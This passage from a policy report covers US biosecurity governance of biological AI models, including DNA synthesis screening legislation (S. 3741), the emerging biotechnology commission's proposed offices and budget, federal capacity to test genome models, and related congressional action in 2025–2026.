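Executive Order 14292 also led to a separate policy on the experiments themselves, which the White House issued in July 2026. It covers "dangerous gain-of-function" work, broadly meaning research that could make a biological agent more harmful. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article in which NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. He added that the whole biomedical research enterprise must monitor risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting them.

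According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies to computer-based research when it results in a plan to create or modify an agent that meets the definition of dangerous gain of function. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design new agents, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved. An American university can therefore train a genome model without violating the policy, but it may not be able to make an agent that the model designs.

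The laboratory stage is a workable place to intervene, because a design may turn out to be useless and a laboratory experiment is easier to define than a dangerous piece of software. Intervening there offers less protection if the developer publishes the model and someone the policy doesn't reach makes the design. The policy also works partly by stopping categories of research, the kind of tool the commissioners criticized. They would probably approve of its requirement that institutions look for risks continuously.

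### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

On 29 January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says the commission's recommendation partly inspired the bill. The bill lists the commission among those who found gaps in federal oversight, and describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy.

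The bill would carry out some of the commission's five tasks and postpone others:

| Commission's task | What S. 3741 would do |
|---|---|
| Identify new risks | Require audits and surprise tests of suppliers, and a government-wide review of oversight; no whistleblower channel |
| Pay for research | Have NIST study models that predict what a sequence does, and run a sandbox; no dedicated money |
| Spread good practice | Have NIST write standards for screening; no training program |
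| Consolidate and enforce policy | Make screening mandatory and plan for consolidation; no immediate change to the Select Agent Program and no laboratory licenses |
| Work with other countries | No diplomatic program, but foreign suppliers would have to screen if they sold to American customers |

*Mandatory screening.* Within a year, the Secretary of Commerce would issue regulations for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and for companies that sell them machines to make it. They would have to screen for "sequences of concern" and verify their customers, whoever paid for the research. Federally funded buyers could buy only from suppliers that complied. Commerce would have to review and update the regulations at least every two years, a clear response to the 13-year delay.

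The secretary would maintain the list of sequences of concern. The public could suggest additions, and officials could use a fast procedure to add sequences provisionally. NIST would develop guidelines for judging novel sequences and build prototype models that predict function from sequence. These provisions only partly answer the commission's objection that lists go out of date, because the screening requirement would still depend on a list. The prototype models would help only if they became accurate enough for suppliers to trust.

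Auditors would examine suppliers' records and test the suppliers at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The attorney general could sue individuals who broke the rules for up to $500,000 and organizations for up to $750,000. The bill's section on lawsuits refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist, a small drafting error that Congress could easily fix.

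Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with good records, and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. Most customers are legitimate, so this would keep screening costs down.

NIST would have a year to set up a sandbox, an environment for testing security tools and forms of oversight. This closely follows the commission's proposal. NIST would report every year on whether any experiments had produced a promising approach.

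The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would give the White House science office 90 days to list every federal biosecurity and biosafety program, find gaps and overlaps, and write a plan to improve them. The office would also have to say whether the government needs a new entity. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) support the bill in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* but call the deadline ambitious. The deadline is also badly timed, because the office would have to consider where to put the new screening regulations up to nine months before Commerce had to finish writing them.

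The bill would replace older federal screening guidelines only if they were voluntary, but the November policy is mandatory for federally funded laboratories. A supplier to universities could therefore face two sets of requirements unless Congress changes the bill or Commerce aligns the two systems.

### Supporters, critics and status

Biosecurity groups support the bill, and mandatory screening has much wider support. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), praised the bill for standards that many leading American companies already follow. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest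 in a safeguard that another industry would operate, but leaders of synthetic DNA companies, which would bear much of the cost, also signed.

Their reasons are partly commercial. Careful screening costs companies money that less careful competitors save, and a law would impose that cost on all of them. Franz argues that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would also have to meet the American standard or lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. This would only partly address the commission staff's worry that American rules might drive business to countries with weaker ones, because researchers abroad could still buy from suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

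Most of the published criticism concerns gaps in the bill. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports passing the bill but calls for dedicated funding for AI screening tools. It also criticizes the provision for a system to detect orders split among several suppliers. Under the bill, the secretary or an independent organization "may" maintain this system, which the post interprets as making it optional. The wording is ambiguous, because suppliers' protocols "shall" include the ability to submit information to such a system, but the bill doesn't clearly require anyone to run it.

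The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to cover sales to foreign customers as well, and to have NIST test screening services against AI-designed sequences. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that Congress may fail to act, the regulated companies may gain too much influence over their regulator, and the rules may not keep up with technology.

S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. AIP's bill tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), shows Klobuchar as the only cosponsor and no action after the bill's introduction. In November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the bill's sponsors to reconcile it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and aim to enact the result early in the next Congress. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

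### One body or many agencies?

Laboratories would gain most from a single body. It could combine duplicate inspections, give scientists one place to ask about unusual experiments, and employ people whose careers depended on doing biosecurity well. Evans and colleagues, who also favor a central hub, argue that decades of patches have produced "a culture of compliance, not curiosity", with policies that the government rarely evaluated. Some of those policies would not have prevented the incidents that led to them.

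The commissioners count Commerce's enthusiasm for innovation in its favor, but it is also a reason for caution. The body would both help companies grow and punish them for breaking the rules, so Hopkins's warning about industry influence would apply strongly. It would also fund some of the scientists it oversaw, which Bloomfield and colleagues wanted to avoid for pathogen data. Congress could reduce the conflict by separating the body's grants from its enforcement, but the commission does not suggest this.

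Transferring power to Commerce would also create practical problems. HHS and the Department of Agriculture run the Select Agent Program and employ specialists in human, animal and plant diseases. Commerce would have to hire such specialists or take them from those departments while inspections continued. The commissioners considered leaving each agency to improve its own work, as a December 2024 federal plan proposed, but rejected this as inadequate. They do not estimate how long a transfer would take or identify what might go wrong.

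The November policy gives some evidence for each side. Existing agencies produced a detailed screening system without a reorganization, but they were 15 months late and divided the work among NIST, HHS, the Department of Agriculture, law enforcement and the agencies that award grants. A supplier will still have to deal with several of them.

The biggest gap in screening is the lack of legal authority over private sales. The November policy does not cover a private company that buys DNA with its own money, and a new body could not require screening of those purchases unless Congress gave it that authority. Congress could give the authority to Commerce now, as S. 3741 would, and keep the present agencies. Consolidation makes more sense for laboratory inspections and the Select Agent Program, where the government already has legal powers but divides them among agencies. It is therefore sensible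 for the bill to require screening first and have consolidation studied separately. If the study favored a new body with the powers the commission describes, Congress would probably have to pass another law to create it.

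## What institutions and expertise would the government gain?

Besides a biosecurity body in the Commerce Department, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology recommends a coordinator in the White House, a senior official for biotechnology in each relevant department, an office to compare American technology with China's, and six research centers at national laboratories. Nearly all of these would deal with biotechnology in general, and the commission seldom says what they would do about biological AI.

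### A coordinator in the White House

The commissioners say earlier attempts to coordinate federal biotechnology work did not keep pace with the science, and that none of them put a senior official in charge. In recommendation 1.1a, they say Congress "must" create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office (NBCO) in the Executive Office of the President. The president would appoint its director, who would manage a small staff and a committee of agencies. The office would write a national strategy, guide long-term research, assess how new biotechnology could affect national security, look for gaps in federal expertise, and help regulators simplify their rules.

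The director would also oversee biotechnology spending from a post at the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. This could be the most useful part of the job, because an agency can ignore a strategy more easily than it can ignore someone who reviews its budget.

Under recommendation 1.2a, each relevant agency would choose an official at about the rank of assistant secretary to lead its biotechnology policy and work with the NBCO. The commission's budget lists 13 agencies and offices and puts the cost at zero, so the commission presumably expects them to appoint current employees. That may be hard, since the commission also says very few officials at that level have training in biotechnology or the life sciences.

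The Office of Global Competition Analysis (1.3a) would use public, commercial and classified information to compare the United States with its rivals in biotechnology, AI and quantum computing. The idea comes from a 2023 Senate bill that did not become law. The commissioners added a "strategic foresight library", where agencies could find data and past studies, and pool forecasts from federal scientists. The office could help answer questions such as whether BioMap's very large model predicts any better than smaller American ones.

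In recommendation 3.3d, the commission asks Congress to give intelligence agencies the resources to make rivals' biotechnology a priority. Five agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, would regularly tell congressional committees what they need and what other work would suffer if they moved staff to this subject. The recommendation does not mention AI models, though a rival's models and training data would be obvious things to study.

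### Research centers and a $5 billion challenge

In Recommendation 4.3a, the commission says Congress "must" establish six Centers for Biotechnology within the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The 17 laboratories would compete to host the centers, each of which would have its own specialty. Scientists from universities and companies could use supercomputers and instruments there that they could not afford themselves.

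The commissioners list "risk-assessment testbeds" among the research infrastructure the country lacks, along with computing power for biotechnology. A testbed is a place to try out a technology under controlled conditions. The commissioners do not say what these testbeds would test or which center would run them. A testbed for biological AI models would fit well at a national laboratory, but that is an inference from a brief mention.

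The largest item in the whole plan is recommendation 4.3b, a $5 billion research challenge to make biology "predictably engineerable". An electrical engineer can calculate what a circuit will do before building it, while a biologist who changes a cell usually has to make the change and see what happens. The commissioners divide the problem into four parts:

- work out how an organism's genes produce its physical traits;
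- develop more precise tools for editing organisms;
- build a "digital twin" of a cell, a computer model that predicts what the real cell will do;
- find early signs that a biological process will work at factory scale.

Biological AI models would be central to the first and third. In Appendix D, the commissioners also call for better AI design tools and for language models trained on DNA and protein sequences. One item is headed "Improve Bio-AI Tools and Encourage Safe Integration into Research", but the text under it covers only faster research, not safety.

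The government would give each team it selected basic funding, more money for reaching set milestones, and a large award for solving the problem. This approach could suit AI well, because funders can check a model's predictions against new measurements. Program managers would have to choose the milestones carefully, though, because teams paid for predictive power have little reason to spend time on safeguards unless a milestone requires them.

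A second challenge (4.3c), which has much less to do with AI, would spend $490 million to make it cheaper and more predictable to move biological products from the laboratory to the factory.

### Who would coordinate, fund and regulate

The NBCO would coordinate, and Congress would provide the money. The Department of Energy would pay for the six centers, and a lead agency that the commissioners do not name would run the $5 billion challenge. The Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency would continue to regulate biotechnology products, while the new Commerce body would enforce rules on biosafety and biosecurity.

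If a university trained a genome model that might help someone design a virus, the NBCO could ask which agency was looking into it. One of the six centers might have supplied the computing power, and could test the model if that center had a suitable testbed. The Commerce body might also test it, if officials decided that a model counted as one of the "advanced tools" it is meant to examine. But the commissioners make none of these offices responsible for testing the model, and the university would not have to submit it.

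### People who could assess a model

The commissioners write that many federal workers have not studied biology since high school. Their proposals in Section 5.1 would cost $223 million over five years, or 1.5 percent of the total:

| Recommendation | Main proposals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1a | Training in biotechnology and AI for federal employees; a common description of biotechnology jobs and skills | $50 million |
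| 5.1b | Required training, security clearances and outside advisers for agencies that deal with national security | $100 million |
| 5.1c | Scientific advice for Congress | $73 million |

Most of these measures would give officials a general understanding of the subject. The Office of Personnel Management would update its courses every year, and NIST would revise the job descriptions at least every three years. An official who had taken such a course might ask better questions about a biological AI model but could not evaluate one.

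A few of the commission's proposals could bring in people with the needed technical expertise. Working experts, rather than personnel officers alone, would judge whether job applicants have the technical skills. The government would also make wider use of exchanges in which its staff and people from industry work in each other's organizations. The commission also wants agencies to keep a group of outside biotechnology experts with security clearances, including former federal employees, whom they could consult on classified questions.

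Congress would also get its own experts. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would hire 50 more scientists and engineers for its technology assessment team, roughly doubling their number. The Congressional Research Service, whose staff shrank by 29 percent between 1985 and 2017, would get more freedom in hiring and pay. A new science adviser's office would answer lawmakers' questions and arrange monthly briefings. These experts could review an agency's evaluation of a model, although the commissioners do not reserve any of the posts for AI specialists.

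### Where the $15 billion would go

The commission asks for "a minimum of $15 billion" over five years. The items in Appendix H add up to $15.142 billion, and they can be grouped by purpose as follows:

| Purpose | Recommendations | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and data | 4.1a–d, 4.3a–c | $8,715 million | 57.6% |
| Industry: investment, factories, product approval and government purchasing | 2.1a–b, 2.2a–b, 2.3a–b, 3.2a, 3.2d | $3,517 million | 23.2% |
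| Biosafety and biosecurity | 4.4a | $1,040 million | 6.9% |
| Intelligence, war games and screening of foreign investment | 2.5c, 3.3c, 3.3d | $475 million | 3.1% |
| Everything else, including new offices, the workforce and work with allies | Remaining items | $1,395 million | 9.2% |

Research would get $8,715 million and industry $3,517 million, together $12,232 million, or 81 percent of the total. That is almost $12 for every dollar of the $1,040 million for biosafety and biosecurity. Counting intelligence, war games and investment screening as safety spending raises the safety figure to $1,515 million, or 10 percent of the total, and lowers the ratio to about eight to one.

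The $5 billion challenge is a third of the budget and nearly five times the amount for biosafety and biosecurity. The NBCO would get $32 million, or 0.2 percent of the budget.

These categories are rough because some research would also improve safety, for example by helping screeners predict what an unfamiliar DNA sequence does. The industry figure includes just over $1 billion for the Independence Investment Fund, which would not invest only in biotechnology. According to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns*, vice chair Michelle Rozo said the commission wanted to set aside part of the fund for biotechnology. Spending is also an imperfect measure of priority because rules can cost the government little to make, and the commission lists export controls and limits on data transfers at $0.

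The $1.04 billion would average $208 million a year and would have to cover laboratory licensing, the Select Agent Program, DNA screening and safety research. The commission does not say how much, if any, would go to testing AI models.

### Can the government test a biological AI model now?

Evaluators can test a chatbot by asking it how to grow a virus and having specialists grade the answer, but a genome model returns probabilities and sequences, which they have to compare with laboratory measurements. Preferably, these measurements are unpublished, so the model could not have seen them in training. If the weights are open, evaluators should also train the model further on viral data, as scientists did with Evo 2, to see what abilities a user could add. The most direct test would be to make the organisms the model designs, but that could be too dangerous.

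The federal office closest to this work is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name changed again because the federal government has begun saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

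According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. It is supposed to focus on three risks: biosecurity, cybersecurity, and chemical weapons.

The office has done some preliminary work in biology. In October 2024 it asked the public how to make chemical and biological AI models safer. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) recommended a standard set of tests for dangerous abilities. The biosecurity organization SecureBio (2026) reports that the office later hired it to develop evaluations of biological threats.

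But its published evaluations mostly concern language models. In 2026 it assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. A NIST list of its work has no entry clearly about a biological AI model, though the office may have tested such models without publishing the results. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person can do.

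Evaluating biological models need not be an enormous job. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* argues that only a very small number deserve federal evaluation because their risks are comparable to those of the most advanced general systems. Its main example is Evo 2, for which one of the center's scholars provided the safety evaluation. CAISI could download an open-weight model like Evo 2 without the developer's agreement, but only after its public release.

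The government also has most of what it needs. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a testing group called TRAINS, which CAISSI oversees. Its members include the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and supercomputers, and the National Institutes of Health, which has biologists. The group had not disclosed which tests it would use. Defense One (2026) reported that a NIST program called AITE planned its first evaluations for August 2026 and was asking outside organizations for unpublished datasets on which to test models. Laboratory measurements could be very useful for those tests, provided that the dangerous ones stayed secure.

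The government could probably carry out a basic test of a biological AI model, but it lacks a published set of tests, an office with a clear duty to run them, and authority to make developers cooperate. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not passed a law giving agencies broad power to regulate AI, in biology or elsewhere.

### Turnover, politics and cuts

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that a later director, Chris Fall, left after three months and NIST's director took over temporarily.

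In May the office signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The next month, the administration reportedly told the office to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the office publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The order apparently had exceptions or did not last, since the office later published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in mid-June.

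Budd's letter also describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of advanced AI models. Those tests measure the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so they are of little use for assessing biological capabilities.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" has undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. Slides from NIST (2025) show that acting officials led finance, legal affairs, standards coordination and one laboratory in June 2025. Acting officials are common early in an administration, so this is only weak evidence of lost capacity. The president's 2026 budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than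 half, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

Staff losses at NIST would do the most damage to the commission's plan. NIST already has to write the DNA screening standards, and the commissioners would also have it develop standards for biological data and a framework of biotechnology jobs and skills for public and private employers. The same few specialists would probably have to do much of this work and also test biological models. The plan's one partial remedy is that agencies could recruit former government employees to the group of cleared advisers.

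### The case against new offices

The commissioners concede that decentralized research "has its strengths". Agencies with different missions fund a wider range of projects, and one agency may support an idea that another has rejected. A coordinator with influence over budgets could reduce waste, but could also mistake a second attempt at a hard problem for a duplicate and cut it.

New offices can also add to the confusion they are meant to reduce, because the NBCO, the Office of Global Competition Analysis, the Commerce body and the intelligence agencies would all assess threats or foreign progress. CAISI already compares American AI systems with those of rivals. *Congressional Panel Charts Path to Biosecurity State* (Kyrylenko, 2025) makes a more political objection, portraying the commission as a group of national security insiders. That worry applies more to the Commerce body than to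 the NBCO, because of the two, only the Commerce body could license laboratories and enforce rules.

The commissioners reply that scattered programs have had decades to coordinate themselves and have not done so. The Federation of American Scientists also lists the lack of a coordinated strategy among the main problems facing American biotechnology. The NBCO would cost little, and its director would have a budget role that earlier coordinators lacked. Agencies have carried out parts of the plan without it, but unevenly. The automated laboratories have far more money than the commission asked for, while no agency appears to be in charge of the public lands program.

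The recent history of CAISI suggests that the NBCO's work on biological AI would also be vulnerable because a White House office depends on the president's support. The president would appoint the NBCO's director and could presumably dismiss them too. A law could set the office's duties and require it to report to Congress, but could not make a president listen to it.

Harvard's Belfer Center proposes relying partly on private auditors, who would check AI systems against the government's safety goals and technical standards from NIST or CAISI. This approach would need fewer federal evaluators and could more easily survive a change of director. The government would still need enough experts of its own to write the standards and notice when an auditor does poor work.

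## What has Congress done with the recommendations?

Congress has enacted several proposals from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology that concern the military or Chinese companies. It has not created the White House office that the commission lists first, the Web of Biological Data (WOBD), or government-wide standards for AI-ready data, though members have introduced bills for all three.

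Defense committees have been the most receptive to the commission from the start. A House Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on the final report on 8 April 2025, the day it came out. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the commissioners, is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles emerging technology. That subcommittee added four biotechnology provisions to the next defense bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025).

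### The National Biotechnology Initiative Act

Senators Todd Young and Alex Padilla, both commissioners, introduced the commission's main bill on 9 April, a day after the hearing. The bill is the U.S. Senate's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* (2025), S. 1387. The House version, H.R. 2756, has the same date.

NSCEB's *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (NBIA)* (2025) describes a bill that would give the president 180 days to set up a National Biotechnology Initiative covering the whole government. The bill would also create the National Biotechnology Coordination Office that the commission proposed. The initiative would last 20 years, with a national strategy, annual reports, and periodic reviews by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's investigative office.

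BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, puts the bill's cost at about $132 million over five years, roughly four times the $32 million the commission budgeted for the office. The difference is presumably because the initiative includes more than the office. The bill would authorize the money, but Congress would have to provide it in a separate spending law.

Like the commission's proposal, the bill would give the office no special duty to deal with biological AI.

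S. 1387 has got as far as a hearing before the Senate health committee, on 19 March 2026. The House bill, which is meant to fix the division of biotechnology among many agencies, has a harder path because it went to five committees: Science, Foreign Affairs, Agriculture, Energy and Commerce, and Education and Workforce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2756 (119th) Policy Lenses*. Each can examine the parts within its jurisdiction, and any of them can hold up the bill.

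The administration's priorities may not help either. *The FY 2026 NDAA* (Schwartz, 2026), a presentation on health provisions in defense law, lists shrinking the government among the aims of the president's December 2025 management agenda. A small office that finds duplicate programs could serve that aim, but it would still be a new office. Young was still making the case in September 2026, when he told Fierce Biotech that he wanted a biotechnology leader in the White House who "has the president's ear" (Maddox, 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*).

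In June 2026, Representative Stephanie Bice, another commissioner, submitted the initiative as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. Her text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would add the initiative and the office to a 2022 research law that already provides for a committee of agencies, so the office would have an existing structure to build on. The amendment does not seem to have reached the House floor, for reasons that also affected several of the data proposals.

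### The bills on biological data

The commission treated the WOBD as more urgent than its other data proposals, but the WOBD was the last of them to become a bill. Members of Congress introduced the Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770) on 11 June 2026, 14 months after the final report. Representatives Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor it in the House. Young and Padilla sponsor it in the Senate with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat.

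NSCEB describes the bill much as it described the original recommendation, with particular emphasis on data that the federal government manages or pays for.

Two bills divide up the proposal on standards, so Congress could pass one half without the other. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907 and S. 4069) covers the data, and the Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act (H.R. 8981), or SCALE Biology Act, covers the measurements behind the data. The SCALE Biology Act would set up a research program at NIST to develop common measurements, methods and procedures for engineering biology, which matches the broader role for NIST in Appendix C of the final report.

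America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832 and S. 4023) would carry out the public lands proposal. It would give the Secretary of the Interior 180 days to begin collecting, cataloging and sequencing the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and microbes. The bill has far more sponsors than the WOBD bill, with six Republican senators, five Democratic senators and seven House members. Several of the senators represent western states with a lot of federal land, including Montana, Colorado, New Mexico and Oregon.

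The bill's 26 listed endorsers include scientific societies, the drug company Eli Lilly, and a conservation group called ConservAmerica. They also include PacBio, QIAGEN and New England Biolabs, which sell sequencing machines or laboratory supplies and could expect to sell more if the bill passed. This commercial interest explains some of the support for the bill, but doesn't make it a bad idea.

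The proposal for cloud labs depended least on Congress, since NSF could fund them under its existing powers. The Department of the Interior could probably also begin sequencing on some of its land without new legislation, but it has not announced such a program, so the Living Library bill would make more difference.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, have endorsed all four data bills and the DNA screening bill, S. 3741. NSCEB publicized the endorsement in August 2026. Both companies would be major users of better public data.

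### Protecting data and companies

Recommendation 2.4a, on treating biotechnology infrastructure and data as critical infrastructure, became two amendments to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, both submitted by Khanna. One covers laboratories and factories, and the other would have the government's cybersecurity agency treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure.

The second amendment seems narrower than what the commission recommended. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* says it would protect "genetic and other sensitive biometric data". Khanna's wording might limit the amendment to data about people, a limit the original recommendation did not have.

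For recommendation 4.2a, on keeping sensitive biological data from China, the Congressional Research Service points to the American Genetic Privacy Act of 2025 (H.R. 2286), which would prohibit the disclosure of certain genetic information to China. The commission had asked Congress to hold hearings on the existing rules first and then add powers where needed, but the bill would impose a ban without that first step. As its title suggests, the bill covers people's genes rather than pathogens.

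The same analysis mentions H.R. 1326, which would have the Departments of Energy and Agriculture work together on research. The bill fits the commission's call for coordination, but the House passed it on 24 March 2025, two weeks before the commission published its final report, so the report can't have caused the vote. Any count of bills that "reflect" the recommendations may also include bills that the report didn't prompt.

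### What became law in December 2025

The National Defense Authorization Act passes every year, so members of Congress try to attach other proposals to it. Each chamber's armed services committee writes its own version. After each chamber passes its version, negotiators settle the differences, and both chambers vote on the result. A provision in a committee's version can be dropped at any of these steps.

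In July 2025, both committees put biotechnology provisions into their versions of the fiscal 2026 act. NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025) presented the Senate version as a way to improve the use of biotechnology across the department. Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, promoted the House version as a gain for service members (*U.S. Warfighter Wins Big with Increased Access to Biotechnology*). Neither statement presented the bill as mainly about AI.

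The final act became law that December. Its best-known biotechnology provision is the BIOSECURE Act, which carries out recommendation 2.5b. The commission had asked Congress to stop companies that work with national security agencies or the Department of Health and Human Services from using Chinese biotechnology suppliers that threaten national security. The BIOSECURE Act applies more generally, restricting federal agencies' purchases of equipment and services from "companies of concern". It also covers contractors and recipients of grants and loans who use those companies for federally funded work.

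An earlier version, which named particular companies, including WuXi AppTec, passed the House in 2024 but did not become law. The enacted version has officials name the companies, and they can draw on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The government must revise the Federal Acquisition Regulation before the restrictions can begin. They then take effect after 60 days for companies on the Pentagon's list and after 90 days for newly designated ones, according to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Act included in final draft NDAA compromise text*. Existing contracts, grants and loans can wind down over five years. Congress also ensured that drug manufacturers would not lose their standing with Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, if the restrictions kept them from signing a related agreement with the Department of Veterans Affairs.

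These delays address the commission's concern about American companies that depend on Chinese contractors. But five years is longer than the three years in which the commission says the United States must act.

The act would affect biological AI through the equipment and services researchers use. If officials listed a maker of DNA sequencing machines, for example, a university with federal grants would eventually have to use another supplier for that work. Sequencing might cost the university more, but its data would be less exposed to the listed company. The act would not stop the university from publishing the sequences or a model trained on them.

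The defense act also includes a provision meant to make the Defense Department's biological data usable for AI-enabled analysis. This is the closest Congress has come to enacting recommendation 4.1b, but it covers only one department, while the NIST standards in that recommendation would apply to research across the government.

The act also creates a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon, provides a new way to fund biomanufacturing, calls for ethical guidelines, and requires reporting on China's progress in biotechnology. The office does some of what recommendation 1.2a would do, but only for the Pentagon rather than for every relevant agency. The defense act also includes the COINS Act, which deals with American investment in China.

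### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The House Armed Services Committee included what the commission called a significant number of biotechnology provisions in its version of the next defense bill (NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026)). Eleven days later, the commission welcomed the Senate committee's version, and Young said his colleagues were making biotechnology "a core component of U.S. defense and intelligence operations" (NSCEB (2026)).

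The provisions the commission highlighted have little to do with AI. They include prizes for biotechnology research, permission to spend an industrial fund on biomanufacturing, a briefing on blood that keeps without refrigeration, and a review of whether military product specifications put biological materials at a disadvantage.

Members tried to add more on the House floor. The commission lists 13 biotechnology amendments they submitted, including the National Biotechnology Initiative, the Living Library, the SCALE Biology program and Khanna's two proposals on critical infrastructure. The list does not include the WOBD or the AI-ready standards.

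The House could consider only the amendments that its Rules Committee had selected and printed in the committee's report. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a running list of the floor amendments, lists most of them alphabetically by sponsor. The proposals from Bice and Khanna do not appear where their sponsors' names would fall, and neither does the SCALE Biology amendment from Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat. The Rules Committee most likely left them out, though its reasons are not public. Much of the amendments' content falls under the jurisdiction of committees other than Armed Services, which is a common reason for excluding an amendment.

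The House did adopt an amendment that could affect the WOBD. It would bar certain nationals of countries of concern from the non-public areas of any national laboratory, with exceptions for permanent residents and authorized laboratory staff. According to the amendment's summary, it applies to visitors seeking access to facilities, information or technology. The commission wants a national laboratory to run the WOBD, so the rule could limit who works with restricted data on site. Its effect on people using the data remotely is unclear.

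The House passed the whole bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Republican leaders planned to merge it later with a disputed measure on voter eligibility. Senate Democrats kept the committee's version off the floor because they opposed the war with Iran and the growth in defense spending, and none of these disputes concerned biotechnology.

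In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the House had passed with the Senate's, which was still at the committee stage. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* also lists only House documents and no agreement between the chambers. The biotechnology provisions for fiscal 2027 are therefore proposals, even though the commission's announcements can make them sound settled.

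### Instructions in spending bills

Congress can also act on the recommendations through annual spending bills. Each bill comes with a committee report that explains what the members want agencies to do. Only enacted text binds an agency, so NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process* goes too far in saying that this report language is "given the weight of law" once the bill leaves committee. Agencies usually follow the reports anyway, since the same committees will decide their next budgets.

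Two House reports for fiscal 2027 come close to the commission's AI-related proposals. One encourages the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to explore a platform that would link AI-ready biomedical datasets without moving them, and connect them to AI models trained on such data. The platform would be a smaller version of the WOBD, limited to one agency and one branch of biology. It would also go slightly further than the commission's proposal, which covers sharing data but not models. But the report asks NIH only to assess whether the platform is feasible.

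The other report supports central coordination of biotechnology. It directs the Office of Management and Budget to add up federal spending on biotechnology across agencies and to report on gaps, overlaps and unclear points in product regulation. The coordination office would do both jobs permanently. A single report would cost much less and might show whether the office is worth creating, but nobody would be responsible for acting on it.

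The House bill on agriculture and drug regulation provides $10 million for pilot programs at the Food and Drug Administration's center for drug evaluation. Unlike the instructions to NIH, this funding is in the text of the bill.

### What members have said about AI and biology

Congress has discussed the risks of biological AI mostly in hearings that were not about a commission bill. On 17 December 2025, the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". The subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, praised AI for speeding up drug discovery, improving protein models and making treatments more precise. He also said the government must keep checking whether "our current safeguards and reporting systems are adequate", according to the committee's *O&I Subcommittee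 Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

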